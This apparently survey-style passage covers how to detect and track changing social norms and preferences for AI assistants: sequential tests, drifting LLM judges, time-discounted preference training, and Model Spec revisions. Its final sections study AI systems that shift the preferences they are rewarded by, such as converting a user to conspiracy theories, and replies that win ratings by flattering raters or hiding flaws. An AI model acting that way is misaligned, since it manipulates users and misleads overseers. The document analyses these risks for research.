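Developers watching a dashboard may be tempted to repeat an ordinary significance test as new judgements arrive. When nothing has changed, a single test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty. Repeating the test after every judgement makes a false alarm much more likely.

A betting scheme solves this problem. A gambler starts with one unit of money and, before each judgement, stakes part of it on the complaint rate having risen. The odds are set so that she cannot expect to gain if the rate has not risen. In that case, her chance of turning one unit into twenty is at most 1 in 20, however long she plays. A developer can therefore check her total after every judgement and raise an alarm when it reaches twenty units, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one.

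This guarantee is stricter than CUSUM's, since a detector that averages one false alarm per 100,000 judgements will eventually raise one. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that the stricter guarantee often means a longer delay. CUSUM's guarantee is probably enough if an alarm only leads the developer to question more people. If an alarm triggers automatic retraining, the stricter one may be worth the longer delay. The betting approach can also provide CUSUM's kind of guarantee. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) uses it to guarantee a minimum average time to a false alarm without a precise model of the data before or after the change.

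To get more from a small number of human labels, Zhang, Cai and colleagues have people label a few cases at each step and a second AI model label many more. The method uses the cases with both kinds of label to estimate how far off the second model's labels are on average, and corrects for this. It then calculates a lower bound on the average error rate since release that holds at all times simultaneously. It raises an alarm when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the original error rate by more than a set tolerance. The guarantee requires independent cases and at least one human label per step, but no assumptions about how conditions change or how good the second model is.

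In one test, the researchers monitored a small language model that answered exam-style questions, with one human label and 15 unlabelled cases per step. From step 200 they gave it harder questions, and its average error passed the permitted level at step 280. The method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for a method that used only the human labels. With GPT-4.1, the best labelling model, the alarm came at step 450. The researchers allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, so a developer who wanted a lower chance of one would have waited longer.

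This test involved an input shift, in which the questions got harder while the correct answers stayed the same. Averaging the error rate since release makes a late change in a norm much slower to detect. If the error rate jumps by 10 percentage points after 10,000 steps and the tolerance is 5 points, the average takes another 10,000 steps to reach the tolerance, even with perfect measurements.

### When the judge is also a language model

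Many companies now have one language model score the replies of another, so a drop in scores may mean that the judge has changed, not the replies. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two possibilities with a fixed set of test cases that people have already rated. The current judge scores one of these cases after every few ordinary items. Since the cases and their human ratings stay the same, only a change in the judge can systematically move the gap between its scores and the human ratings.

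Li used two collections of about 1,500 items each, one of assistant replies and one of summaries. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, with a change after item 300, and Li ran 60 streams per condition. In one condition the judge switched from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised the mean score by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table compares a betting test with a repeated significance test and with Page–Hinkley, which is closely related to CUSUM.

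| Method | False alarms without a change, replies / summaries | Judge switch detected, replies / summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Betting test | 3% / 3% | 97% / 83% |
| Page–Hinkley, calibrated on 60 stable streams | 8% / 3% | 8% / 40% |
| Repeated significance test | 75% / 67% | 73% for replies, over a quarter of them before the switch |

The betting test's typical delay was about 500 items. Li also gave the judge stricter instructions, which made the product look worse than it was. The method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs with replies and in every run with summaries. It needed up to 300 items after an apparent fall in quality to do this. Compared with having the expensive judge score every item, the full system cost about 64% as much, and a version that cost 21% as much missed most real falls in quality.

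Li's design does not detect norm drift, because the human ratings are frozen. If people become stricter and the judge stays the same, the gap between the judge and the ratings doesn't change. If a new version of the judge follows the stricter norm, the test counts this as drift in the judge. Li accepts that the ratings need refreshing from time to time. To detect norm drift, a developer would have people rate the same replies again.

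Combining all situations into one score can also hide a change. When quality fell on only one topic, Li's monitor missed the drop at every budget tested if it pooled the topics, but could detect it if it tracked them separately. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports the same problem with changes in a model's own behaviour. Those changes were concentrated in a few dimensions and would not have shown up in an overall score.

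Monitoring each kind of situation separately takes much more data. Suppose an assistant works in 100 equally common kinds of situation, and the complaint rate rises from 1% to 2% in one of them. The overall rate rises only to 1.01%, too small a change to detect in any reasonable time. By Lorden's formula, a separate CUSUM for that situation would need about 2,900 judgements from it, which means collecting about 290,000 across all situations.

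### Why a looser norm goes unnoticed

In the coarse-language example, suppose the limit is 0.5 and the assistant stays at 0.4. If the limit falls to 0.3, every reply breaches the norm and complaints follow. If the limit rises to 0.7, the replies are still acceptable and the pattern of complaints does not change, so D is zero and no detector that relies on complaints can find the change.

Liu and colleagues don't face this problem because their system receives the whole constraint after each round. It declares a switch when the latest change is more than about three times the recent average, and it can do so within one round because the reports are exact. In their example, a network controller that doesn't reset keeps restricting traffic after an upgrade has removed the bottleneck. Similarly, an assistant that misses that a norm has loosened stays needlessly stiff, and users who find it dull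 may leave without saying why.

A system close enough to the limit to draw some complaints gets a weak signal when the norm loosens. By the formula, a CUSUM would need about 7,400 judgements to detect a fall in complaints from 1% to 0.5%, compared with 2,900 for a rise from 1% to 2%. Many monitors don't check for loosening at all. Li's main monitor, for instance, responds only to lower scores, so a more lenient judge can't trigger it. Fewer complaints could also mean people have given up complaining.

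### Panels, repeated cases and small trials

To find out whether a limit has risen, someone has to judge behaviour above it. Suppose that 30% of people object to language at 0.55, slightly over the limit, and that this share falls to 10% when the norm loosens. By Lorden's formula, detecting the change would take about 100 judgements of such replies, at a rate of one false alarm per 100,000 judgements. Borderline replies are much more informative than ordinary ones because opinion about them changes more.

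A panel can provide these judgements without offending any users. But the developer pays for every answer, even in years when nothing changes, and has to keep recruiting, since a fixed panel misses changes that come from new people entering the population. Panel members also read replies out of context. Someone who is paid to rate a joke may react differently from someone who receives it at work.

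Showing the same replies each time rules out input shift as an explanation. Giving them to new people sampled in the same way prevents panel members from repeating remembered answers. But the set of test cases has to be large enough. In Li's results, the betting test caught the judge switch in only 7% of runs with 50 cases, one scored after every 20 items. It took 200 cases, one after every five items, to reach the detection rates in the table. Human ratings also vary from one occasion to the next, so tests that use them will probably need more cases. Cases can also become less useful with age, for example when a joke depends on last year's news.

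The assistant could also test the limit itself by using language at 0.55 in a small share of its replies. This shows how real users react in real situations, but it deliberately breaks the norm as the assistant knows it. If it writes a million replies a year and 1% are trials, about 3,000 people a year will object while the norm is unchanged. Most of them may not complain. If only one in ten does, the complaint rate in the trials falls from 3% to 1% when the norm loosens, and the assistant needs about 1,250 trials instead of 100 to detect the change.

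Developers could limit the harm by running trials only with users who have agreed to them, although people who volunteer for coarser language are probably more tolerant of it than other users. Even a few trials of privacy norms would be wrong, because the assistant would have to disclose someone's information to learn whether they mind. Developers should rely on panels and invented cases for those norms instead.

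### Detecting a change or updating all the time

Gama and colleagues distinguish methods that adapt only after evidence of a change from methods that adapt continuously, for example by averaging recent data. Which is better depends on how the norm moves. Suppose again that people report the limit 100 times a year, with an error standard deviation of 0.2. One assistant averages the last 126 reports, the best number for a drift of 0.02 a year. The other keeps its old estimate until an alarm from a CUSUM that is tuned to a fall of 0.3 and gives one false alarm every ten years on average.

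| | Averaging 126 reports | Waiting for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Limit falls overnight from 0.6 to 0.3 | Still 0.15 too high after 63 reports, or about seven and a half months | Alarm after about 6 reports, or three weeks |
| Limit falls by 0.02 a year | Typical error of 0.02 | Little reaction until the limit has moved by about 0.15, which takes seven and a half years |

CUSUM responds slowly to gradual change because a report raises W only if it is closer to the new level than to the old one. W therefore tends to return to zero until the norm has moved halfway to the new level. A CUSUM tuned to smaller changes would react sooner to drift but later to a sudden fall.

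An assistant can average recent reports and discard the old ones when a detector finds a sudden change. A false alarm then makes its estimate less accurate until it has collected 126 reports again, which takes more than a year. That loss is acceptable once in ten years, but it would be far too much in the office chat where norms are looser on Fridays, because a sensitive detector could discard everything twice a week.

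## Updating language models as preferences and rules change

An assistant that stores a norm as a number can update it as soon as people report a change. Updating a language model takes more work, because training spreads the influence of each old judgement across billions of parameters. A developer can retrain the model on newer judgements, use a smaller model to choose among its replies, or send it the current rules as text with each request.

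### How old choices become noise

Developers commonly use the 1952 Bradley–Terry model to convert people's choices between pairs of replies into a reward r for each reply. The model puts the probability that people prefer reply a to reply b at σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal rewards give 50%, and a reward 1.39 higher for a gives 80%. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) applies this formula to the language model itself. A reply's reward depends on how much more likely the language model is to write it than it was before this stage of training, and DPO adjusts the language model until the rewards fit people's choices.

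Neither method uses the date of a choice. Suppose a developer asks one person a week to choose between a casual and a formal reply. For 80 weeks everyone picks the casual one. A scandal then changes the norm, and for the next 20 weeks everyone picks the formal one. With all 100 choices, the Bradley–Terry estimate is that 80% of people prefer the casual reply, as if the last 20 people had made mistakes. But for a developer who wants to follow the present norm, the 80 older choices are wrong. Even if everyone kept picking the formal reply, the estimate would take another 60 weeks to fall to 50%.

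### Discounting old comparisons

*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) makes the reward depend on time, so the probability that a person prefers a to b at time step t is σ(r(a, t) − r(b, t)). Its method, Non-Stationary DPO, estimates the rewards at the present step T from the whole dataset, but multiplies the loss for a comparison from step t by γ^(T−t−1), with γ between 0 and 1, so older comparisons count less. Online learners use the same discounting, but this method applies it to stored data before release.

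With γ = 0.95, the 80 old choices in the example have 35% of the total weight, so the estimate for the casual reply falls from 80% to 35%. Ten weeks later it would be 21%. The drawback is that the 100 choices together have only as much weight as 20 fresh ones.

Son and colleagues also bound the gap in expected reward between the trained model and the best possible one. They call this gap regret, although it concerns only the present step and is not a total over rounds. It depends on the number of comparisons n, the number of parameters d, and a known limit B_T on the path length of the best parameters. The proof splits the error in the estimated parameters into two parts. Ignoring constants, these are

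- a learning error of √(d/n), which comes from having a limited number of imperfect choices, and
- a tracking error of B_T·√(d/n) / (T(1 − γ)^(3/2)), which comes from drift.

The regret bound is their sum times roughly √(T(1 − γ)). A γ close to 1 makes the tracking error large, because old choices keep their weight. A small γ makes the multiplier large, because few choices count. Setting γ = 1 − √(B_T/(dT)) gives a regret of order

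d · √B_T · n^(−1/4),

up to logarithmic factors, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many comparisons. For fixed preferences, standard methods achieve n^(−1/2), where four times as many are enough. By the full formula, the bound tends to zero only if B_T grows more slowly than n. When a norm drifts steadily, extra years of data therefore don't remove the error, just as in the online case.

The proof covers only models whose scores are a linear function of fixed features, which is not true of a full language model. It also needs comparisons from every time step, which a developer who collects judgements once, before release, does not have.

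In the experiments, accuracy is the share of new comparisons that the trained model ranks in line with the latest preferences. Random guessing would give 50%. Every experiment except the one on the artificial problem used the 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 2.

| Data | Simulated change over 100 steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial problem, 2,000 comparisons | Preferences turn gradually in the middle third | Over 80% for any γ from 0.5 to 0.97, with plain DPO worst |
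| Survey questions on global issues | US answers blend into German, Japanese or Brazilian ones | Over 60%, against about 55% for methods that ignore time |
| General requests, 10,000 comparisons | One reward model replaces another at step 51, 66 or 81 | Up to about 20 points better than methods that ignore time |
| Potentially harmful requests, 15,000 comparisons | Labels shift gradually from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety | Over 10 points better than plain DPO |

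Without drift, the new method did as well as plain DPO. The simpler approach of adding the date to each prompt made no meaningful difference. In the artificial problem, B_T is about 3.1, so the formula gives a γ of about 0.94, well inside the range that worked.

The largest gains came when the change was recent and nearly all the answers reversed. With the general requests, the two methods did about equally well when 70% or fewer of the comparisons reversed. Real norms have rarely moved that much. In some tests, the researchers also used the date of the change to set γ, but a developer would first have to detect the change. For a change at step 81, their rule gives γ = 0.76, so the last comparisons before the change get less than 1% of the weight of the newest.

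### Forgetting only what has changed

Discounting all old judgements at the same rate also reduces the weight of those that are still valid. Someone who used to like short answers and now wants long ones still wants them to be correct. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small model of about 100,000 parameters to choose among candidate replies. The small model predicts how a user will rate each reply and tracks its confidence separately for different features of users and replies. When a prediction error is larger than the recent average for that user, the method lowers its confidence only in the features involved, and so tries more alternatives there.

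The researchers tested their method on PRISM, a dataset of ratings that 1,500 people gave to replies from 21 language models, and simulated drift by flipping some users' preferences. At moderate drift, the method scored 4 points higher than always choosing the reply with the best predicted rating. It beat methods that discount or drop all old data alike by 3 to 10 points. Models that stopped learning after initial training scored 0.480, worse than picking replies at random (0.537).

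Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy say that the detection delay is a single interaction. Their proof shows how fast the error tracker rises after a shift, but it puts no limit on false alarms, and the method makes a correction in about 40% of interactions. Such frequent corrections are tolerable here because each one is small.

Other recent methods have passed similar tests with simulated users. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) updates a model using what users write back, without asking for ratings. The updated model won over 85% of comparisons after 50 exchanges, and one test reverses the user's preferences after 250 exchanges. However, the same language model simulates the user and judges the replies. *PREFER* (2026), which studies personalised summaries of reviews, gradually moves a simulated user's interest from one topic to another. The method's estimates of that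 interest follow with a lag, and a version that chooses its material partly at random recovers better, probably because it keeps trying topics it had ranked low.

*Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning, describes training objectives that penalise a model for departing from earlier, approved behaviour. A heavy penalty protects rules that still hold from being forgotten, but it also makes the model slower to drop rules that people have abandoned.

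### New raters, fixed components

Even a well-chosen discount requires another round of training. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, avoids this by updating only a model of the raters:

1. From a large set of comparisons, the developer learns a few reward components, each of which scores replies in a different way, and a set of weights for each rater. A rater's reward for a reply is the weighted sum of the components.
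2. For each request, the language model writes several candidate replies. A jury of simulated raters ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner.
3. Later, the developer puts a small selection of the original questions to new people. With the components unchanged, the developer fits weights for these people and adds them to the pool of jurors.

Fitting a handful of weights takes little data. Freedman cites earlier work in which ten comparisons per person were enough.

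The test used six components from a questionnaire on moral values: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Freedman wrote typical weights by hand for simulated raters from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. The fitted weights put pairs of replies in the same order as the true weights in 86–91% of cases. This shows that the fitting works when the components are right, but Freedman assumed the values for each century.

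When raters from earlier centuries stay on a jury, it can choose answers that present-day raters do not favour. Juries drawn equally from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries answered questions on gender equality, marriage and witchcraft under four voting rules. In all twelve combinations of question and rule, these mixed juries most often chose an answer that the 21st-century jury did not favour under any rule. On gender equality, they most often chose the 16th-century jury's answer under two rules and the 20th-century jury's under the other two.

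Freedman's remedy is a sliding window that keeps only jurors recruited in the last ω periods. The distance between the jury's values and the population's is at most the sum of the average error in the fitted weights, the sampling error from having a limited number of jurors, and a staleness of (ω − 1)δ/2. Here δ is the most the population's values can move in one period. With δ = 0.02 a year, a five-year window has a staleness of at most 0.04, and a one-year window has none. But a shorter window contains fewer jurors, and with six components, Freedman expects the sampling error to fall so slowly that halving it takes about 32 times as many jurors.

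The bound compares the jury with the population only on the fixed components, so it omits an important source of error, which is any concern that none of those components measures. If people begin to object to assistants that imitate friendship, and no component scores replies for that, no choice of weights will capture the objection. The developer would have to learn new components, which is the most resource-intensive part.

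### Keeping the rules outside the model

A developer can add a new concern more easily if the norms are stored as text. For *Align on the Fly*, Xu, Chern and colleagues (2023) collected 957,778 rules. All but about 4,000 are Chinese laws and regulations, and the rest come from school textbooks, professional codes and a collection of everyday situations. For each question, a search program finds the rules most similar to it and passes them to the language model with the question. When a law changes, the developer edits the text, and the next reply can use the new version.

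Xu and colleagues tested 15 language models on multiple-choice questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for GPT-4 and the average gain across all 15.

| Questions | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with rules | Average gain, 15 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese law exam | 57.2 | 62.3 | 3.3 |
| Law, written by GPT-4 from the stored rules | 84.4 | 94.7 | 8.3 |
| School lessons on morality | 84.6 | 86.4 | 0.6 |
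| Everyday social norms | 56.1 | 56.6 | 3.7 |
| Professional ethics, written by GPT-4 from the stored rules | 96.6 | 97.7 | 3.2 |

The rules helped most with legal questions that GPT-4 had written from the same collection, where the right passage nearly states the answer. GPT-4 got 97.8% of these right when given the exact rule instead of search results, so imperfect search had lowered its score by about three points. On everyday norms, GPT-4 barely improved, and one of the strongest open models dropped from 53.4% to 49.8%. Laws have official wording that a program can look up, but for social norms GPT-4 had to write explanations of people's verdicts on 1,000 situations, which cover only a small part of everyday life.

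The rules stayed the same throughout the main experiments, so the results don't show whether a model obeys an edited rule that contradicts what it learned in training. A direct test would be to reverse some rules and count how many answers change accordingly. Someone also has to notice that a norm has changed before they can edit the store.

### Written rules and their revisions

Companies that develop language models also write down how they want the models to behave. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in May 2024. The table draws on OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) and *Model Release Notes* (2026) and, for the latest revision, Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

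| Revision | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 12 February 2025 | More emphasis on customisation and open debate |
| 12 September 2025 | Principles for agents, such as staying within an agreed scope |
| 27 October 2025 | Guidance on signs of delusion and mania, and on emotional reliance |
| 18 December 2025 | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 |
| 18 August 2026 | Clearer rules on relationships with teenagers and on false premises |
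| 29 October 2026 | Reorganisation around five values, a default on following social norms, less style guidance |

These rules fit the sparse-switching model. Since September 2025, the intervals between the revisions in the table have ranged from six weeks to eight months. The developer knows the date and wording of every change, so it doesn't need a statistical detector. Anthropic's written rules also changed in a single step in January 2026, when the company published a new constitution for its Claude models that replaced a list of separate principles with explanations of the reasons behind them.

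A long revision can change little of substance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October 2026 text with its predecessor and found the two similar in philosophy and practice, so counting revisions or edited lines would overstate how far the norm moved.

The time a revision takes to reach users varies, and sometimes the behaviour changes first. OpenAI updated GPT-5 on 3 October 2025 to respond better to people in distress, 24 days before it published expanded guidance on mental health. The text can also change before the behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the Spec usually aims zero to three months ahead of the present, and training may lag behind it. That range is a target, not a measured delay. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), says that when the October 2026 revision appeared, OpenAI said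 its models did not yet fully reflect it and that it was exploring new training methods.

Users of older models may wait much longer. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but kept it available to developers building products on it. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested several models against the Spec with 596 short conversations. GPT-4o complied in 72% of them, OpenAI o3 in 80%, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. They note that some of the rise is expected because the Spec changed after the older models were trained. Grading the same stored replies against an old and a new version of the Spec would show how much of the rise came from those changes. GPT-5 Thinking also graded the replies and may have favoured its own.

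A revised Spec records what OpenAI wants, which may differ from what the public accepts. OpenAI says it usually revises the Spec in response to public feedback, problems found in development, policy changes and new products. It gathers public views but does not describe regular surveys that would reveal a drifting norm. The new default on following social norms makes such surveys more important, because the model still has to know the current norm.

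### What a test on real judgements would need

Every test of drift described above simulates the change, even when the original ratings came from people. The simulations leave out much of what makes tracking hard. A reward model, unlike the participants in the kidney studies, scores the same reply the same way each time, and most real shifts in opinion are less clean than a flipped preference.

A more realistic test would use dated human judgements, collected over several years, with

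- the same prompts and replies in every wave, to rule out input shift,
- new raters sampled in the same way each time, along with some returning ones, to reveal cohort replacement,
- a few comparisons repeated within each session, to measure noise, and
- a strict division by date, so that the developer trains the model and chooses γ or the window length before seeing any later judgements.

The test should compare each method with a model that never updates and with one that uses only the latest wave. It should also include stable topics, where a good method changes nothing.

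Such a test needs a lot of data if norms move slowly. Suppose the share of people who prefer one reply rises from 50% to 52%. Researchers would need about 9,800 independent judgements in each wave to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise to 60% would take about 390. Topics on which opinion moved quickly would therefore give a clearer answer for the same money.

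Developers that have kept dated comparisons could start without waiting years. They could show the old pairs of replies to new raters, train on the old choices and some of the new ones, and hold back the rest of the new choices for testing. They would need records of how they recruited and instructed the original raters so they could repeat the process.

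## When the system changes the norms it follows

Raters recruited five years from now will have spent those years using AI assistants. If they accept coarser language than today's raters do, the cause may be unrelated to AI, or the assistants may have got them used to it. The methods discussed so far treat both cases the same way, because they compare a system with the current norm regardless of how that norm came about.

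### Low regret through influence

Suppose people initially expect a coarseness of 0.2, but the assistant uses 0.8 in every round. The loss in each round is again the distance between the two. If each round moves people's expectation 1% of the way towards what they read, the gap starts at 0.6 and shrinks by 1% a round. The total loss approaches 0.6/0.01 = 60, which is an average of 0.006 per round over 10,000 rounds.

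The assistant ignores all feedback and learns nothing, yet its regret is low. People expect almost exactly 0.8 for most of the run, so 0.8 is also the best single action in hindsight, and static regret is zero. Dynamic regret, measured against a comparator that matches people's expectation in every round, is 60. The expectation moves a total distance of 0.6, for which gradient descent guarantees only that dynamic regret is at most 148.

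If the assistant had used 0.2 from the start, people would still expect 0.2 and the total loss would be zero, but regret does not show this.

### Opponents that react and people who adapt

Theorists have studied a related problem in which an adaptive opponent can make each loss depend on all of the system's past actions, unlike an oblivious opponent, which ignores them. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that standard regret "loses much of its meaning" against an adaptive opponent. Standard regret scores alternative actions as if the opponent would still react to the ones the system really took, which could not happen. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) also finds no natural interpretation of standard regret in this case.

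An algorithm can even exploit the flaw by repeating an action that always provokes an opponent into giving every action a high loss in the next round. The algorithm will have almost no regret, since every alternative looks just as bad.

Arora and colleagues propose policy regret instead. It compares the system's total loss with the loss that a fixed action y would have had if the system had really played it throughout, including the opponent's reactions to it:

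Policy regret = Σ f_t(x_1, …, x_t) − min_y Σ f_t(y, …, y).

No algorithm can keep policy regret sublinear against every adaptive opponent. Suppose a system picks its first action by tossing a coin. If it picks the wrong one, the opponent imposes a loss of 1 in every later round, whatever the system does. The expected loss over 10,000 rounds is about 5,000, while always playing the right action would have led to no loss. Standard regret is zero, because no later action could have reduced the loss.

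A system can limit its policy regret if the opponent remembers only the last m actions. It runs an ordinary learning algorithm but repeats each chosen action for τ rounds, with τ greater than m, and gives the algorithm only the average loss over those rounds. If the original algorithm has regret R(T) after T rounds, the modified one has a policy regret of at most τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ. For an algorithm with √T regret, the best τ gives a bound of order T^(2/3).

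These bounds are less useful when influence lasts. For a system that acts once a day, with R(T) = √T and people's reactions depending on the last 60 days, the best τ over 10,000 rounds is about 417. The bound is then about 3,900, or 0.39 per round. The system would also have to keep its behaviour unchanged for more than a year at a time, which is too slow for a norm that also moves for other reasons. Some changes of mind never wear off, in which case m has no limit.

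People whose views a system shapes also differ from an adaptive opponent in a more basic way. The opponent reacts to raise the system's loss, and that loss remains a valid measure of how badly things went. When people get used to coarse language, the system's loss falls because they now judge it by a different standard. Policy regret does not correct for this, as the example shows.

| Measure over 10,000 rounds | Result for the assistant that always uses 0.8 |
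|---|---|
| Static regret | 0 |
| Dynamic regret | 60 |
| Policy regret | 60 |
| Total loss, judged by people's original expectation | 6,000 |

Policy regret includes the discomfort of the transition but adds nothing once people have adapted. The last row is 100 times larger only because it is measured against the original expectation, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer that standard or the adapted one.

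### Retraining towards a self-made norm

Regular retraining can also hide a system's influence on norms. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that affect the outcomes they are meant to predict. It defines a model as performatively stable if it fits the outcomes that follow from its own use, and shows when repeated retraining leads to such a model.

Suppose that people would expect language with a coarseness of 0.3 if the assistant did not exist, and 0.3 + 0.5x if the assistant's language has a coarseness of x. A developer who starts at 0.3 and retrains on the current expectation every year moves to 0.45, then 0.525, and eventually approaches 0.6. At 0.6, the assistant matches the norm, so further retraining changes nothing and checks against current opinion find no error, even though the assistant's influence accounts for half of the coarseness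 that people expect.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a review also titled *Performative Prediction*, explain that a model can become accurate either by learning what people are like or by steering them towards its predictions. "Performative power" is their term for how much a platform can steer its participants. A widely used assistant presumably has more of it than one with a few hundred users.

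Current users may also change while everyone else stays the same. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves bounds on how well a model generalises when its predictions affect a sample, the whole population or both, and finds a fundamental trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. In the worst case, the predictions misleadingly come true in the sample while the population does the opposite. In the coarse-language example, a developer who asks only long-standing users would conclude that 0.6 is acceptable, and the assistant would then offend newcomers who expect 0.3.

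### Bob and the conspiracy theories

A model of this problem has to allow the person doing the judging to change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) build such a model in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* by extending the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. In a Markov decision process, a system in state s takes an action a, receives a reward (the opposite of a loss) and moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends on s and a.

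A Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, adds a cognitive state θ, which includes anything that affects a person's evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′). The transition probabilities, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), cover both the world state s and the cognitive state θ, so an action can change the world, the person or both. Because the same event can have a different value under each θ, a developer has to decide which θ to use when evaluating it.

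In the paper's main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob believes the theories for as long as the system keeps showing them, and returns to his original views when it does nothing. Under each set of views, Bob values a single step as follows.

| Action | Original Bob | Converted Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

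Over ten steps, the original Bob values the system doing nothing at 100 and constant conspiracy theories at −1,000. The converted Bob values the system doing nothing at −1,000 and constant conspiracy theories at 1,000. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous because no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

If each step is scored by how Bob judges it at the time, the system should convert him. Converting him scores −100 for the first step and 100 for each of the next nine, a total of 800, compared with 100 for leaving him alone. Dynamic regret likewise computes each round's loss from the norm in force in that round.

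### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose evaluation should count. The table assumes that Bob starts with his original views, except where noted.

| Notion | Evaluation that counts | Result for Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's at each moment | Converts him if there are at least three steps | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
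| Final reward | Bob's at the end | Converts him even in a single step | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone, but keeps him converted if he starts that way | Locks in early views |
| Natural shifts reward | The views Bob would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Rules out helping him improve on those views |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob's at each moment, but the system may not alter how his views develop | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |
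| Myopic reward | Bob's now, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone, but keeps him converted if he starts that way | Ignores later harm and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One view that the developer selects | Depends on the selection | Somebody has to select it |
| ParetoUD | All the views Bob could come to have | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |

A recommender system that maximises clicks over time uses something close to real-time reward. Standard training from human feedback is closer to final reward, because raters compare replies after reading them. A reply can then score well because it flatters the raters or hides its flaws from them.

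Initial reward can still lead a system to influence people, even though their later views don't count. A therapy chatbot that learns what a client approves of while he still endorses unhealthy thinking will go on encouraging that thinking after he has begun to doubt it. The system may even change someone to satisfy their earlier self. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life. Under initial reward, the system should push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would later judge the reward to be −10 per step. The same is true under natural shifts reward, because he would have kept the ambition if the system had not intervened.

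Looking only one step ahead does not prevent influence either. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces trust later, so a myopic recommender chooses it. With a longer horizon, the system can take the loss of trust into account, but it also has time to influence people in slower ways and benefit from it. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of DR-MDPs with two reward functions, real-time reward favours influence over a long enough horizon whenever the average reward after influence is higher than the best achievable without it.

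The paper's own ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight. It permits a policy only if every reachable version of the person finds it at least as good as inaction. It then picks a permitted policy to which no other permitted policy is better for one version without being worse for another. For Bob, even one step of conspiracy theories out of ten would lower the original Bob's total from 100 to −10, so only inaction qualifies.

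Most of these notions leave the original Bob alone, but a second example with exactly the same numbers makes it harder to justify adopting one of them. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired she doesn't want nudges, but once energised she wants them, including at times when she is tired. Many people who would protect Bob would nudge Diana. No rule based only on rewards and transitions can treat the two differently, so the decision has to depend on something outside the model, such as what a conspiracy theory is or what exercise does for people.

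One objection is that the original Bob's −100 is too small. If he dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should rate the first step so low that no later gains can compensate. Carroll and colleagues reply that the converted Bob could then raise his own ratings, and each would keep trying to outweigh the other. Adding up the two selves' rewards also assumes that they are comparable, which philosophers and economists dispute.

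The model also assumes that the developer knows every reward function, knows how actions change θ, and can say what inaction would be. Inaction is hard to define for an assistant that millions of people already use, since withdrawing it would change their lives too. Carroll and colleagues point out that knowing less would make the choice harder. They expect the model to extend to the changing norms of a whole society.

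### Past, present, future and reflective preferences

Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for fast food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order a burger. Carroll and colleagues use this case to show that each of her preferences has some claim to be followed.

Alice made the earlier request to bind herself, and an assistant that drops it at the first craving is useless for that purpose. However, a rule that always favours earlier preferences would prevent her from ever changing her mind.

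Following a user's current preference respects her as the person who has to live with the result. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that optimising for current preferences risks shifting or manipulating them. For example, an assistant can prompt a user to ask for a burger by mentioning burgers at the right moment, and then fulfil her request.

Alice's future preferences have the advantage of hindsight, since she may know more about her health in ten years than she does today. But her future approval may result from the assistant's influence. If it soothes her worries about her diet, she may become truly satisfied with a life that would have horrified her at the start.

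The philosopher Richard Pettigrew offers a compromise in his 2019 book *Choosing for Changing Selves*. As Tomašev and colleagues summarise it, a rational choice follows a weighted combination of the values of one's past, present and anticipated future selves. No single moment has complete authority, but the outcome then depends on the weights. With the numbers from Bob's case over ten steps, constant conspiracy theories win if the converted Bob gets more than about 35% of the weight. If the system leaves Bob alone, no converted Bob will ever exist, so it is unclear whether he should have any weight. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise the general difficulty of weighting past, present and future, and object that the approach treats a person as a series of moments and ignores the practical unity of a life.

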